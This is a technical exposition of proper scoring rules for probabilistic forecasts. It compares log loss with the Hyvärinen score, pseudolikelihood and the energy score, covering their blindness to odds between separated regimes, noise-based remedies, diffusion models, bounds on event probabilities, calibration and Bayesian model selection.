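Two servers share a power supply, so they are nearly always up or down together. Both are down with probability 0.199, both are up with probability 0.799, and each is the only one up with probability 0.001. If a forecaster swaps the two larger probabilities, the excess log loss is 0.83 nats, as before, but the excess loss under pseudolikelihood, which scores the prediction of each variable from the others, is only 0.0045 nats.

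Under both the true distribution and the forecast, if one server is down, the other is almost certainly down too. When the first server is down, the true chance that the second is up is 0.5%, while the forecast gives 0.125%. Pseudolikelihood penalizes that small discrepancy but never directly compares the probability of "both up" with that of "both down".

An evaluator who knows which outcomes are far apart can compare them directly, using the clique construction from the section on other local rules. Linking "both up" to "both down" and applying the log score to that pair adds 0.83 nats to the excess, and the normalizing constant still cancels. This is harder for an image with hundreds of pixels, because each regime contains a huge number of configurations, and the ratio of two configurations' probabilities doesn't give the ratio of their regimes' total probabilities.

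Local rules for counts have a similar problem. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2022) defines a discrete Fisher divergence from the ratio q(x − 1)/q(x), which compares the probabilities of neighbouring counts, and uses it in place of the likelihood to update beliefs about a model's parameters. If a model mixes two well-separated distributions, this ratio hardly depends on the mixing weight wherever data are likely to fall.

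In a test on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, the method gave almost no information about the mixing weight when the two were widely separated, but it recovered the right weight when they overlapped. The method's theoretical guarantees still apply in the separated case, but the method may need far more data than anyone has.

### Mixing in a reference density

Zhang and colleagues repair the Fisher divergence by mixing both p and q with a broad density m that covers all the regimes and the gap between them. They then compare βp + (1 − β)m with βq + (1 − β)m, where β is between 0 and 1. In the machine example, with β = ½ and m = N(0, 9), the excess for the reversed odds rises from 0.00001 to about 0.04. It rises because m sets a common level, and each regime's height above that level now affects the gradient where readings are common.

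This version scores the original forecast and is strictly proper, since different forecasts remain different after mixing. But it requires the normalizing constant, because the evaluator has to add q and m in the right proportions.

Letting the forecaster supply the constant without checking it would not work. Suppose β = ½ and the forecaster submits 2p + m, falsely claiming that it integrates to one. The mixture is then ½(2p + m) + ½m = p + m, which is proportional to the true mixture, ½p + ½m, so the dishonest forecast gets a perfect score.

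Zhang and colleagues avoid needing Z during training by fitting an energy function to data mixed with random draws from m. They then estimate the normalizing constant once and subtract m's share. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted model from 3.52 to 0.17 on four separated clusters with unequal weights, and from 0.22 to 0.01 on three concentric rings. Both tests were in two dimensions, where numerical integration can find the constant.

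An evaluator could do the same by replacing some outcomes with draws from m and asking for a forecast of the altered outcomes. The evaluator could then grade that forecast with the ordinary Hyvärinen score, without any normalizing constant, but recovering the forecast of the original outcomes would require the constant. Where the fitted mixture is slightly too low, subtracting m's share can also leave a negative density.

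### Adding noise

Adding normally distributed noise to every reading can also fill the gap. Each regime becomes wider but keeps its share of the probability. The table shows the excess loss from reversing the odds when we add the same noise to the forecast.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
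| 2 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.010 |

Adding noise to the readings can't add information about the odds, and the values in the log column never rise. But the Hyvärinen score becomes thousands of times more sensitive to the odds, because more readings fall where the gradient depends on the odds. With too much noise, the regimes merge into one broad hump and the score's sensitivity falls.

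The right amount of noise therefore depends on the separation. If the regimes were at ±20, noise with a standard deviation of 3 would leave an excess of less than one billionth. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves a related result for mixtures of linear regressions, that at a fixed noise level, the slope of the loss with respect to a candidate model's mixing weight tends to zero as the true components move apart. Using several noise levels avoids having to guess the separation in advance.

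Another way to bridge the gap is to flatten the density by raising it to a power below one, which physicists call raising the temperature. This is less reliable than adding noise because, as Wenliang and Kanagawa point out, it changes the odds. In the machine example, taking the square root of the density and renormalizing turns 20:80 into about 33:67, whereas adding noise keeps the odds at 20:80.

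As with denoising score matching, the score is proper for the noisy reading, not the original. To grade an existing energy function, the evaluator must also blur exp(−E) by averaging it over the noise around each point. The normalizing constant cancels from the resulting gradient, but the average is itself an integral. With little noise, the average covers a small neighbourhood and may be easy to estimate, but the score remains insensitive to the odds between the regimes. If the noise is large enough to join the regimes, the average must cover both, which can be very difficult in many dimensions.

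Some training methods add noise only to the data and gradually reduce it to zero. Zhang and colleagues show that the scoring rule becomes insensitive to the odds between separated outcomes again as the noise disappears.

### When diffusion models recover the odds

Diffusion models avoid blurring an energy function by learning the log-density gradient separately at each noise level. To generate a sample, they start from pure noise and follow the gradients through progressively lower levels. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can produce the right odds even though the gradients at the lowest levels barely depend on them. The gradients at intermediate levels depend on the odds and largely determine which regime a sample ends up in.

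The training loss averages the squared errors of the gradients over all the noise levels. Dennehy and colleagues define a sensitivity index L, the smallest possible ratio of this loss to the squared error in the mixing weight. If the loss is ℓ, the estimated weight is within √(ℓ/L) of the true weight. They prove that, for two normal components with equal spread, L is above a positive bound that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

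For components nine standard deviations apart, L is about 0.3 (the paper gives 0.27 in one place and 0.37 in another). A loss of 0.01 then guarantees the weight only to within about 0.2, so a model with a small loss may still have badly wrong odds. A loss of 0.0001 would guarantee the weight to within about 0.02.

L also depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much time the model spends at each noise level. If the schedule allots less time to the levels where the gradients depend on the odds, L falls roughly in proportion. Dennehy and colleagues tested this on a ten-dimensional mixture, using the exact gradients and 100 sampling steps. As L fell, the mixing weight in the samples became more biased and more variable, although the centre and spread of each component remained accurate. Since the gradients were exact, the errors must have come from the limited number of steps.

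The same pattern appeared with compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. With a standard schedule, the proportion of ones in the generated samples had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule that reduced L by a factor of ten, the relative error was 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked just as good, so a visual check would not have revealed the error. Methods that speed up sampling by taking fewer steps could have the same problem.

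*When Scores Learn Geometry* describes a more general form of this contrast. For noise with a small standard deviation σ, the gradient's information about where the data lie is stronger than its information about how probability is distributed there, by a factor proportional to 1/σ². A model can therefore learn what realistic outcomes look like long before it learns how often each kind occurs.

The index is hard to use as a routine check because computing it requires the true weight and true gradients. For the digits, Dennehy and colleagues had to use trained models in place of the true gradients. Their explicit bound covers only mixtures of two normal distributions.

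The loss over many noise levels scores a family of blurred forecasts, and the guarantee applies to samples that pass through all of them. It provides little assurance about an energy function taken from the lowest noise level. In the machine example, we could replace the gradient at that level with the one for the reversed odds and hardly change the loss. A user who then calculated the chance of failure from the energy at that level would get 80% instead of 20%.

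### Classifying noise levels

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, add a loss that depends on the energies themselves. They add different amounts of noise to the data and ask the model to identify which noise level each point came from. If the levels are equally common, the probability that a point y came from level i is

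qᵢ(y) / (q₁(y) + … + q_N(y)),

where qᵢ is the model's density at that level. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct level. In place of each normalizing constant, the model learns an adjustable offset.

Suppose half the readings in the machine example are the originals and half have noise with a standard deviation of 20 added. A reading of −5 then has an 82% chance of being an original. A forecaster who reverses the odds of failure would say 94%, because the reversal makes the density of originals at −5 four times as high and hardly changes the density of noisy readings there. Readings near −5 are common, so this error can affect the loss even if no readings fall in the gap.

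The noise levels must be far enough apart for the classification loss to register the odds between separated outcomes. As two levels approach each other, the loss turns into a comparison of how fast the log density changes with the noise level, and OuYang and colleagues show that this comparison is also insensitive to the odds.

The classification loss is not strictly proper by itself, because multiplying the density at every level by the same function c(y) leaves all the classification probabilities unchanged. OuYang and colleagues therefore add denoising score matching at every level and prove that only the true densities minimize the combined loss. At high noise levels, the gradients are informative across the gap, which forces c(y) to be constant there as well.

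The training data were mixtures of 40 normal components in up to 128 dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the combined method had a classification loss of 4.4, while score matching alone had 384. Yet their Fisher divergences were almost the same, at 6.9 and 6.8, so a comparison based on gradients would not have shown the difference. Score matching alone also produced slightly better samples in that test.

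A low classification loss is expected from a model trained to minimize it, but other tests support the result. The combined method's log densities matched the exact ones much better in experiments that connected a two-component mixture to a 40-component one. OuYang and colleagues also estimated a free-energy difference, which is, up to a physical factor, the logarithm of the ratio of two normalizing constants. For a small molecule in water and in a vacuum, adding the classification loss to an existing method changed the estimate from 27.3 to 29.0, with uncertainties of about 0.4. The reference value was 29.4. They acknowledge that their experiments are small and leave images and text to future work.

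The combined loss scores the original forecast if zero is one of the noise levels, but it also needs a forecast at every other level. An evaluator with only one energy function E would have to compute the noisy forecasts by blurring exp(−E). Blurring doesn't change the total mass Z, so Z cancels from the classification probabilities. But if the noise is much wider than the distance between the regimes, the blurred function is almost exactly Z times a known normal density, so computing it is about as hard as computing Z.

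## What a low score implies about event probabilities

People usually consult a forecast to learn the probability of some event, such as a frost tonight or a machine failure this week. Suppose a forecast Q has a small divergence from the true distribution P. Propriety alone does not limit how far Q(A), the forecast probability of an event A, can be from the true probability P(A), since it only ensures that the divergence is never negative. Bounding this difference requires a separate inequality for each scoring rule.

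### Pinsker's inequality

If the log-score divergence is d nats, then for every event A

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(d/2).

Pinsker's inequality limits the error in a forecast probability to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the error to √0.01, or 0.10, so if the forecast gives a 30% chance of frost, the true chance is between 20% and 40%. The same limit applies to every event, including complicated ones that nobody considered when making the forecast.

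The proof has two steps. First, grouping the outcomes into "A" and "not A" discards information, so it can't increase the divergence. This leaves a yes-or-no forecast with true probability p and quoted probability q. Second, the slope of this forecast's divergence with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the size of the slope is at least 4|q − p|, and integrating from p to q gives a divergence of at least 2(q − p)².

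The cap is often close to the actual error. A forecast that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads has a divergence of 0.0204 nats, which gives a cap of 0.101, and the actual error is 0.10. In the machine example, where the forecaster reversed the odds of failure, the divergence of 0.83 nats gives a cap of 0.64, and the forecast chance of failure was off by 0.60.

Pinsker's inequality also bounds the extra expected loss from basing a decision on the forecast. Suppose each action has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome. If no event probability is off by more than 0.10, then no action's expected loss is off by more than 0.10. Someone who picks the best action according to the forecast therefore has an expected loss at most 0.20 higher than someone who knows the true probabilities.

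An error of 0.10 would be very large for a rare event, but the log score limits the error more tightly than Pinsker's inequality does. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the forecast probability must be between about 0.05% and 4.4%. A forecast probability of zero gives an infinite divergence, however rare the event is.

The penalty is that severe only when the forecast is exactly zero. If an event has a true chance of one in a million and the forecaster gives it a chance of 10⁻²⁰, the expected excess loss is only 0.00003 nats. Over 10,000 such forecasts, there is a 99% chance that the event never happens, in which case the average loss does not reveal the mistake.

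For conditional forecasts, an average divergence of 0.02 nats means the average error is at most 0.10, but individual forecasts can be much worse. A forecaster could give a 3.5% chance to an event whose true probability is 50% in one forecast out of fifty, give the true probability in the other forty-nine, and still have an average divergence of 0.02 nats.

### From the Hyvärinen score to the log score

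No single constant converts a small Hyvärinen divergence into a small log-score divergence for every forecast. But many forecasts Q have a positive constant r for which, whatever the truth P,

log-score divergence ≤ (Hyvärinen divergence) / r.

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022) show in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* that this is equivalent to the log-Sobolev inequality, which mathematicians developed to study how quickly random processes approach equilibrium. They point out that r is a property of the forecast, not of the unknown truth, so an evaluator can in principle calculate it from the energy function.

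Langevin dynamics is a continuous-time version of the Markov chains that draw samples from Q. A point drifts towards lower energy while random noise moves it around. If the point starts as a random draw from P, the log-score divergence between its distribution and Q initially falls at a rate of exactly twice the Hyvärinen divergence. If the process converges quickly to Q from any start, the Hyvärinen divergence must be large whenever the log-score divergence is large. But the Hyvärinen divergence can be tiny even when P and Q are far apart if an energy barrier slows the process down.

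For a normal forecast with variance c, r is 1/c. The table compares the bound with the actual excess log loss when outcomes follow N(0, 1).

| Forecast | r | Hyvärinen divergence | Bound on excess log loss | Actual excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, ¼) | 4 | 4.50 | 1.125 | 0.81 |
| N(0, 4) | 1/4 | 0.28 | 1.125 | 0.32 |
| N(0, 100) | 1/100 | 0.49 | 49 | 1.81 |

The bound holds in each case but is loose for the vague forecasts. It is exact when the forecast has the right variance but the wrong mean, so it would not hold in general with a larger r.

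Applying Pinsker's inequality to the bound caps the error in any event's forecast probability. For the forecast N(0, 4), the cap is √(1.125/2), or 0.75. The largest actual error is for the event that the outcome falls within 1.36 of zero, which has a true probability of 83% and a forecast probability of 50%. The cap is valid but would be little help to a decision-maker.

Finding r is easiest if the energy curves upwards everywhere. If its curvature is at least α in every direction at every point, then r is at least α. Adding a bounded bump to such an energy reduces r by at most a factor of eᵇ, where b is the difference between the bump's highest and lowest values. But b can easily be large in many dimensions, which makes the guarantee very weak.

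Reversing the odds of the two-regime forecast from the previous section gives a log-score divergence of 0.83 and a Hyvärinen divergence of 0.0000104, so r for this forecast is at most 0.0000104/0.83, or about 0.000013. To guarantee that no event probability is wrong by more than 0.10, the Hyvärinen divergence would have to be below about 0.00000025. Moving both centres by 0.0007 standard deviations would reach that limit, so the inequality is correct but useless in practice for this forecast.

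Koehler and colleagues prove a parallel result for pseudolikelihood, which scores how well a forecast predicts each discrete variable from the others. The log-score divergence is at most C times the pseudolikelihood divergence, where C depends on the forecast. If the forecast treats the variables as independent, C is 1. For the two servers that nearly always fail together, C must be at least 185, because the log-score divergence was 0.83 and the pseudolikelihood divergence was 0.0045.

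Adding noise provides another route, which doesn't depend on r. If we add independent normal noise with variance v to both the outcome and the forecast, the log-score divergence falls as v increases, at a rate exactly equal to the Hyvärinen divergence between the noisy versions. For distributions with finite variance, the log-score divergence approaches zero as v grows, so its original value is the integral of the noisy Hyvärinen divergence over all v from zero to infinity. In the machine example, raising the noise's standard deviation from 2 to 3 adds 5 to v. The Hyvärinen excess stays a little above 0.02 over that range, so the excess log loss falls by about 0.12.

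A small Hyvärinen divergence over the whole range of noise thus limits the error on every event, but the evaluator needs the gradients of the blurred forecast, which can be hard to compute. Dennehy and colleagues prove a related result about recovering the odds between two regimes from imperfect measurements of the gradients. Under their conditions, gradients at a suitable noise level allow a smaller worst-case error than any method can achieve from the original gradients alone. The theorem guarantees only a twofold reduction in squared error, but the examples in the previous section suggest that the reduction can be far larger.

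### How much data score matching needs

A model fitted to data may likewise have a low Hyvärinen score on that data and still get event probabilities wrong. Koehler and colleagues prove that, if the model class contains the true distribution, the expected excess log loss of a model fitted by score matching is at most proportional to the complexity of the class divided by the smallest r in the class. They measure complexity by how well the scores of models in the class can match random noise.

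With a very large sample, the fitted model is close to the truth, so only small departures matter, and the Poincaré constant replaces r. This constant is the smallest number C for which the variance of any smooth function of the outcome is at most C times the average of its squared gradient. If C is small and the functions in the model are smooth, score matching needs only moderately more data than maximum likelihood. Matching maximum likelihood exactly requires the stricter condition that Nagai and Yano found.

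If the truth has separated peaks, C is large and score matching can be very inefficient. Koehler and colleagues study the energy (x² − a²)²/(8a²), which gives two peaks at −a and +a, each with a spread of about 1. They add a parameter that raises one side relative to the other through a smoothed step near zero. For some combination of the parameters, the variance of score matching exceeds that of maximum likelihood by a factor of at least a constant times exp(a²/8). Moving the peaks from ±5 to ±10 multiplies this lower bound by about 12,000. In their simulations, score matching also got exponentially worse as a increased.

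Separated peaks are not always a problem, however. *Provable benefits of score matching* (Pabbaraju, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2023) studies models whose energy is a polynomial of fixed degree in n variables. The Hyvärinen score is quadratic in the coefficients, so solving a system of linear equations gives the best fit. The paper proves that computing the likelihood or its gradient is intractable in general, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

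The proof turns a logic puzzle into an energy function. Each variable is true near +1 and false near −1. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes the term (x₁ − 1)²(x₂ − 1)²(x₃ + 1)², which is zero if at least one part of the clause holds. Adding (1 − xᵢ²)² for each variable keeps the low-energy points near ±1. When the energy is scaled up enough, nearly all the probability lies near the puzzle's solutions, if it has any. A fast method for computing the normalizing constant would therefore make it possible to solve such puzzles quickly, which few computer scientists think can be done.

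Yet the number of samples that score matching needs grows only polynomially with n, as it does for maximum likelihood, even though these distributions can have many separated peaks. A polynomial of low degree can't change sharply in the gap between two peaks while staying nearly flat everywhere else, so any change to the coefficients also alters the gradients where data are common. This is consistent with the result of Koehler and colleagues, because the smoothed step they added can change sharply in the gap alone. A flexible neural network can too, so this guarantee does not extend to one.

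The polynomial result also concerns estimating coefficients, not finding event probabilities. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that sampling from these models is intractable in general too. A researcher could know every coefficient exactly and still have no practical way to calculate the chance that a particular variable is positive.

These guarantees hold only for a large enough sample, and they don't specify how large. *Finite Sample Bounds for Learning with Score Matching* (Smedira, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit bounds for polynomial energies. For n variables and a polynomial of degree d, a sample size proportional to nᵈ⁺¹ times a second factor is enough to estimate the coefficients that show which groups of variables interact directly. The second factor depends on the size of the coefficients and the tails of the distribution, can be very large, and may itself grow with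 n. With ten variables and degree four, nᵈ⁺¹ alone is 100,000. The bound proves that the required sample size grows polynomially, but it is too pessimistic to use for planning a study.

### Threshold events and the energy score

Recall that the energy score with β = 1 is proportional to the average CRPS of the forecast's projections onto lines in all directions. Each threshold t on a line in direction u corresponds to the event that the outcome's projection, u·x, is at most t. Geometrically, the outcomes that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. "The average temperature of these five towns is below 10 degrees" is an event of this kind. The energy-score divergence is therefore

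d(P, Q) = k × average over directions u of ∫ [P(u·x ≤ t) − Q(u·x ≤ t)]² dt.

The constant k is 1 in one dimension, π/2 in two and 2 in three. The energy score averages squared errors over all half-space events.

Suppose a temperature forecast has a CRPS divergence of 0.02 degrees. Over any range of ten degrees, the average squared error in the threshold probabilities is at most 0.002, so a typical error is at most about 0.045. The error at an individual threshold can be much larger, such as 0.5, but an error that large can extend over a range of at most 0.08 degrees.

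If the forecast density is never higher than M, an error can't appear and disappear that suddenly. Suppose the forecast probability is too low by e at some threshold. Moving up from there, the true cumulative probability can't fall and the forecast one rises by at most M per degree, so some error remains for at least e/M degrees. If the forecast probability is too high, the same argument works moving down. The squared error therefore contributes at least e³/(3M) to the divergence, which gives

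e ≤ (3Md)^(1/3).

For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of one degree, M is about 0.4, so if the divergence is 0.02, no threshold error can exceed 0.29. Lowering this limit to 0.10 requires a divergence of about 0.0008.

A forecast's probabilities can be further off for events that are not half-spaces. In the earlier example with two standard normal quantities and a correlation of 0.8, treating them as independent raised the energy score by only 0.025, and no half-space probability was wrong by more than about 18 percentage points. But the forecast gave a 50% chance that both quantities are on the same side of zero, when the true chance is 80%.

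A forecast with a small CRPS divergence can still give completely wrong probabilities for intricate events. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster puts equal probability on 100 evenly spaced points: 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The forecast cumulative probability is off by at most 0.005, and the CRPS divergence is about 0.000008. Yet the forecast gives probability one to the event that the outcome is exactly one of those points, when the true probability is zero. In the Fourier formula given by Waghmare and Ziegel, the weight on a frequency u in n dimensions is proportional to 1/|u|ⁿ⁺¹, so fine patterns like this one add very little to the divergence.

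The energy score also penalizes errors about rare events lightly. If a forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome that has a 1% chance and lies 10 units from the usual one, the CRPS divergence is only 0.01² × 10 = 0.001. Under the log score, the same forecast has infinite expected loss.

### What an observed average can bound

These inequalities all use the divergence, but an evaluator observes only the average loss, which is the divergence plus the unknown entropy of the true distribution, apart from sampling error. If the entropy can't be negative, the average loss is still an upper bound on the divergence, again apart from sampling error.

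This works for the log score when outcomes are discrete, because the entropy is then at least zero. An average log loss of 0.02 nats, which a forecaster gets by always assigning 98% to the outcome that occurs, implies that the average error on any event is at most 0.10. The bound is much less useful when outcomes are hard to predict. The honest forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has an average log loss of 0.611. From that number alone, Pinsker's inequality shows only that the error is at most 0.55, although it is actually zero.

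For densities, the entropy can be negative, so the average log loss alone does not bound the errors in event probabilities. The log loss also depends on the units, so recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100, about 4.6, to the loss of every forecast. The evaluator can avoid both problems by rounding the outcomes and scoring the probability of each rounded value, but that requires a normalized forecast.

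The entropy of the CRPS is the integral of F(z)(1 − F(z)), where F is the true cumulative distribution, so it is never negative. If a forecaster's average CRPS is 0.5 degrees, the divergence is therefore at most 0.5 degrees, and for a fixed forecast, the thresholds where the forecast probability is off by 0.5 or more can cover at most 2 degrees in total. The average energy score also bounds its divergence, because its entropy is half the average distance between two independent outcomes and so is never negative.

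The entropy of the Hyvärinen score has the opposite sign. It equals −½ E|∇ ln p(X)|², which is never positive and has no lower bound. The average score is therefore a lower bound on the divergence, and a large positive average shows that a forecast is bad. A negative average does not show whether a forecast is good or bad. For example, the perfect forecast averages −0.5 when outcomes follow N(0, 1). The forecast N(0, 2) has almost the same average when outcomes follow N(0, 0.01), even though its standard deviation is 14 times too large and its divergence is about 49.5.

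### When a low loss implies calibration

Pinsker's inequality guarantees accurate event probabilities only when the model's divergence from the truth is small. The model with the lowest log loss in its class may still have a large divergence, because the class may not contain anything close to the truth.

Suppose half of all days start cloudy and half start clear. It rains on 90% of the cloudy days and 30% of the clear ones. A model with one parameter, q, forecasts rain with probability q on cloudy days and 1 − q on clear days. The log loss is lowest at q = 0.8, the average of the 90% of cloudy days with rain and the 70% of clear days without it. The fitted model therefore forecasts an 80% chance of rain on cloudy days, when the true frequency is 90%, and a 20% chance on clear days, when it is 30%. More data won't correct these errors, and minimizing the Brier score also gives q = 0.8.

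Replacing every 80% with 90% and every 20% with 30% would fix the calibration and reduce the average log loss by 0.032 nats. The miscalibration term in the decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel describe is exactly the reduction in average loss from the best relabelling of this kind. If a model class allows any relabelling of its own forecasts, its best member must be calibrated, because otherwise relabelling would improve it. The one-parameter model isn't calibrated because it can't raise both forecasts at once.

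Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran developed this idea for yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). They consider only relabellings that change smoothly with the original forecast. A model is close to calibrated, in a sense that tolerates small shifts in the forecasts, if and only if no such relabelling reduces a proper loss by much. They suggest that well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition, which would explain why many are calibrated without special adjustment. In a related 2023 paper, they and Kalai prove that minimizing squared error over all networks of a given size also gives calibration within many subgroups, except at a limited number of sizes.

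The argument depends on training until almost no improvement in the score remains, but the errors that can remain at that point depend on the rule. In the machine example, changing the chance of failure from 80% to the correct 20% lowers the expected log loss by 0.83 nats, so training on log loss would be very unlikely to leave the mistake in place. The same correction lowers the expected Hyvärinen score by only 0.00001. Score matching could therefore stop within 0.001 of the best possible score and still put the chance of failure at 80%, even if the model class contains the true distribution.

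## Comparing forecasters over a record of outcomes

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator scores both on the same outcomes and averages the differences between their scores. The evaluator then checks whether the average is far enough from zero, relative to its standard error, to rule out luck.

Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1), forecaster A predicts N(0, 1), and forecaster B predicts N(0, 2). B's log loss exceeds A's by 0.347 − x²/4, which averages 0.097 nats with a standard deviation of 0.354. After about 54 independent outcomes, the expected average difference is two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold. Reaching that threshold with the Hyvärinen score takes 72 outcomes. If the evaluator scored A and B on separate sets of outcomes, they would need five times as many for each forecaster under the log score, because random variation in the outcomes would no longer largely cancel.

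The differences are often not independent. Five-day forecasts issued every day overlap, so one surprising storm worsens the scores of several of them. Diebold and Mariano's test, one of several that Waghmare and Ziegel list, accounts for this dependence in its standard error. More recent tests by Henzi and Ziegel and by Choe and Ramdas stay valid when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly and stops once they seem decisive.

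### Bets and Bayes factors

All of this works for any proper rule, but under the log score, one forecaster's total lead over another is also the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave the whole record. Suppose A forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day and B forecasts 50%. A gives the outcome 1.4 times as much probability as B on a rainy day and 0.6 times as much on a dry day. If it rains on seven of ten days, the Bayes factor is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or 2.28. Someone who started out thinking A and B equally likely to be right should now favour A by 2.28 to 1. A's total lead in log score is ln 2.28, or 0.82 nats.

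A's lead over B in total log score is also the logarithm of the factor by which A's money would grow in a bet against B. Suppose B offers odds that B considers fair, paying 2 for every 1 staked on the right outcome, and each day A stakes all their money, 70% on rain and 30% on dry. A's money is multiplied by 1.4 on each rainy day and by 0.6 on each dry one, so after ten days, seven of them rainy, A has 2.28 times the starting sum. If B's probabilities are correct, A can't expect to profit, and the chance that A's money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 20. A lead of ln 20, about 3 nats, is therefore evidence that B's probabilities are wrong, however often the evaluator checks, though it doesn't show that A's are right.

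Both interpretations require normalized forecasts. A forecaster whose density integrates to 1.01 gains 0.01 nats per outcome, which after 1,000 outcomes amounts to a spurious Bayes factor of about 21,000.

### Joint and successive forecasts

A joint forecast of two outcomes is made up of a forecast of the first and a forecast of the second given the first. By the chain rule, q(x₁, x₂) = q(x₁) q(x₂ | x₁), so the log score of the joint forecast is the sum of the log scores of the two parts. The evaluator can therefore score a long record all at once or one outcome at a time and get the same total.

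The Hyvärinen score has no such property. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The honest joint forecast has an expected score of −2.78, but the expected scores for x₁ alone and for x₂ given x₁ are −0.50 and −1.39, which add up to −1.89. The joint score differentiates ln q(x₂ | x₁) with respect to both x₁ and x₂. When the evaluator scores one outcome at a time, x₁ is already fixed, so the score for x₂ omits the derivative with respect to x₁.

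The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares a forecaster who ignores the correlation with one who has the right correlation but puts both means 1.5 too high.

| Mistake | Excess log loss, either way | Excess Hyvärinen, joint | Excess Hyvärinen, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ignored | 0.51 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| Both means 1.5 too high | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.47 |

Both methods are valid, because adding up proper scores for marginal and conditional forecasts always gives a proper score (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014, *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*). But the two totals weight mistakes differently, so the evaluator has to say which one applies.

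An unnormalized model may be practical to score only on all the outcomes jointly. If it gives only a joint energy E(x₁, x₂), the forecast of x₂ given x₁ is easy to score, because x₁ is a constant and the unknown factor cancels. But the forecast of x₁ alone requires an integral over x₂, which doesn't cancel because it depends on x₁. Scoring one outcome at a time therefore takes little computation only for models that supply a separate energy for each successive outcome.

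### Choosing between Bayesian models

A Bayesian model with an unknown parameter needs a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the parameter before seeing any data. Averaging the model's forecasts over the prior gives a forecast of the data. The Bayes factor between two models compares these forecasts, but it can depend heavily on how vague the prior is.

Suppose 25 measurements, each with variance 1, have an average of 0.8, which is four standard errors from zero. In model 1 the true mean is zero, and in model 2 it is unknown, with a normal prior centred on zero. The table gives model 2's lead, which is negative when model 1 is ahead.

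| Standard deviation of the prior | Lead in log score (log Bayes factor) | Lead in joint Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | −2.8 | 7.0 |

A researcher who picks a very wide prior just to seem neutral can reverse the conclusion. A flat prior is worse, because its arbitrary height multiplies the Bayes factor.

*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) replaces the log score with a homogeneous rule, mainly the Hyvärinen score, so that the arbitrary constant cancels. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (Dawid, Musio and Columbu, 2017) does the same for discrete outcomes.

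The difference between joint and successive scoring matters a lot here. With a flat prior, model 2's joint lead is ½nȳ² − 1, where n is the number of measurements and ȳ is their average. For normal linear models with a known variance, selecting a model by its joint lead is equivalent to using Akaike's information criterion, a standard method that applies a fixed penalty for each parameter. If the true mean is zero, nȳ² exceeds 2 in about 16% of studies, so selecting by joint score includes the unnecessary parameter that often, no matter how much data is collected.

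Scoring one measurement at a time corrects this. Model 2 forecasts measurement i from the average of the earlier ones, which adds a little uncertainty. If the true mean is zero, this makes its score worse than model 1's by 1/(2i) on average, and the total average gap grows like ½ ln n. The random part of the difference stays bounded, so model 1 eventually wins, but the average gap grows slowly and is only about 7 after a million measurements. If the true mean is some nonzero θ, model 1's score is instead worse by ½θ² per measurement on average, so it falls behind much faster.

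Dawid and Musio also give general conditions under which successive scoring picks the true model from a finite list. The total divergence between the models' successive forecasts must grow without limit, and faster than the random fluctuations in the scores. The total grows without limit if an infinite record would distinguish the models with certainty and each step's divergence is at least a fixed multiple of a standard distance between the forecasts. The result holds for almost every parameter value that the prior allows.

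For normal forecasts, the Hyvärinen divergence is at least the log-score divergence divided by the forecast variance. This gives the required bound as long as the forecast variances are bounded above. The paper's condition is instead that they are bounded away from zero, which appears to be a mistake. Even under suitable conditions, a model that is simpler than the true one can win the comparison if its errors in the mean shrink quickly enough.

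### The Hyvärinen factor

Outside simple normal models, the successive forecasts rarely have a formula. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, compute them with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of possible parameter values and reweights it as each outcome arrives. They call the difference between two models' total scores the H-factor. Under assumptions they describe as strong, they prove that its average per outcome converges to the difference between the models' Fisher divergences from the truth.

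In the first experiment, one model fixes the variance at 1 and estimates the mean, while the other fixes the mean at zero and estimates the variance. When only one model could match the data, both the Hyvärinen factor and the Bayes factor favored it. When both could, neither criterion favored either model. But when the data came from N(4, 3), which neither model can match, the two criteria disagreed.

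| Best fit to N(4, 3) | Excess log loss | Excess Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| N(0, 19) | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The Hyvärinen factor favours a forecast centred four units away from the data, because it penalizes vagueness lightly and overconfidence heavily. More data would strengthen that result. Shao and colleagues say the choice between the criteria in such cases depends on preference and practical considerations, but a user who mainly cares about the log score should expect the Hyvärinen factor to be misleading here.

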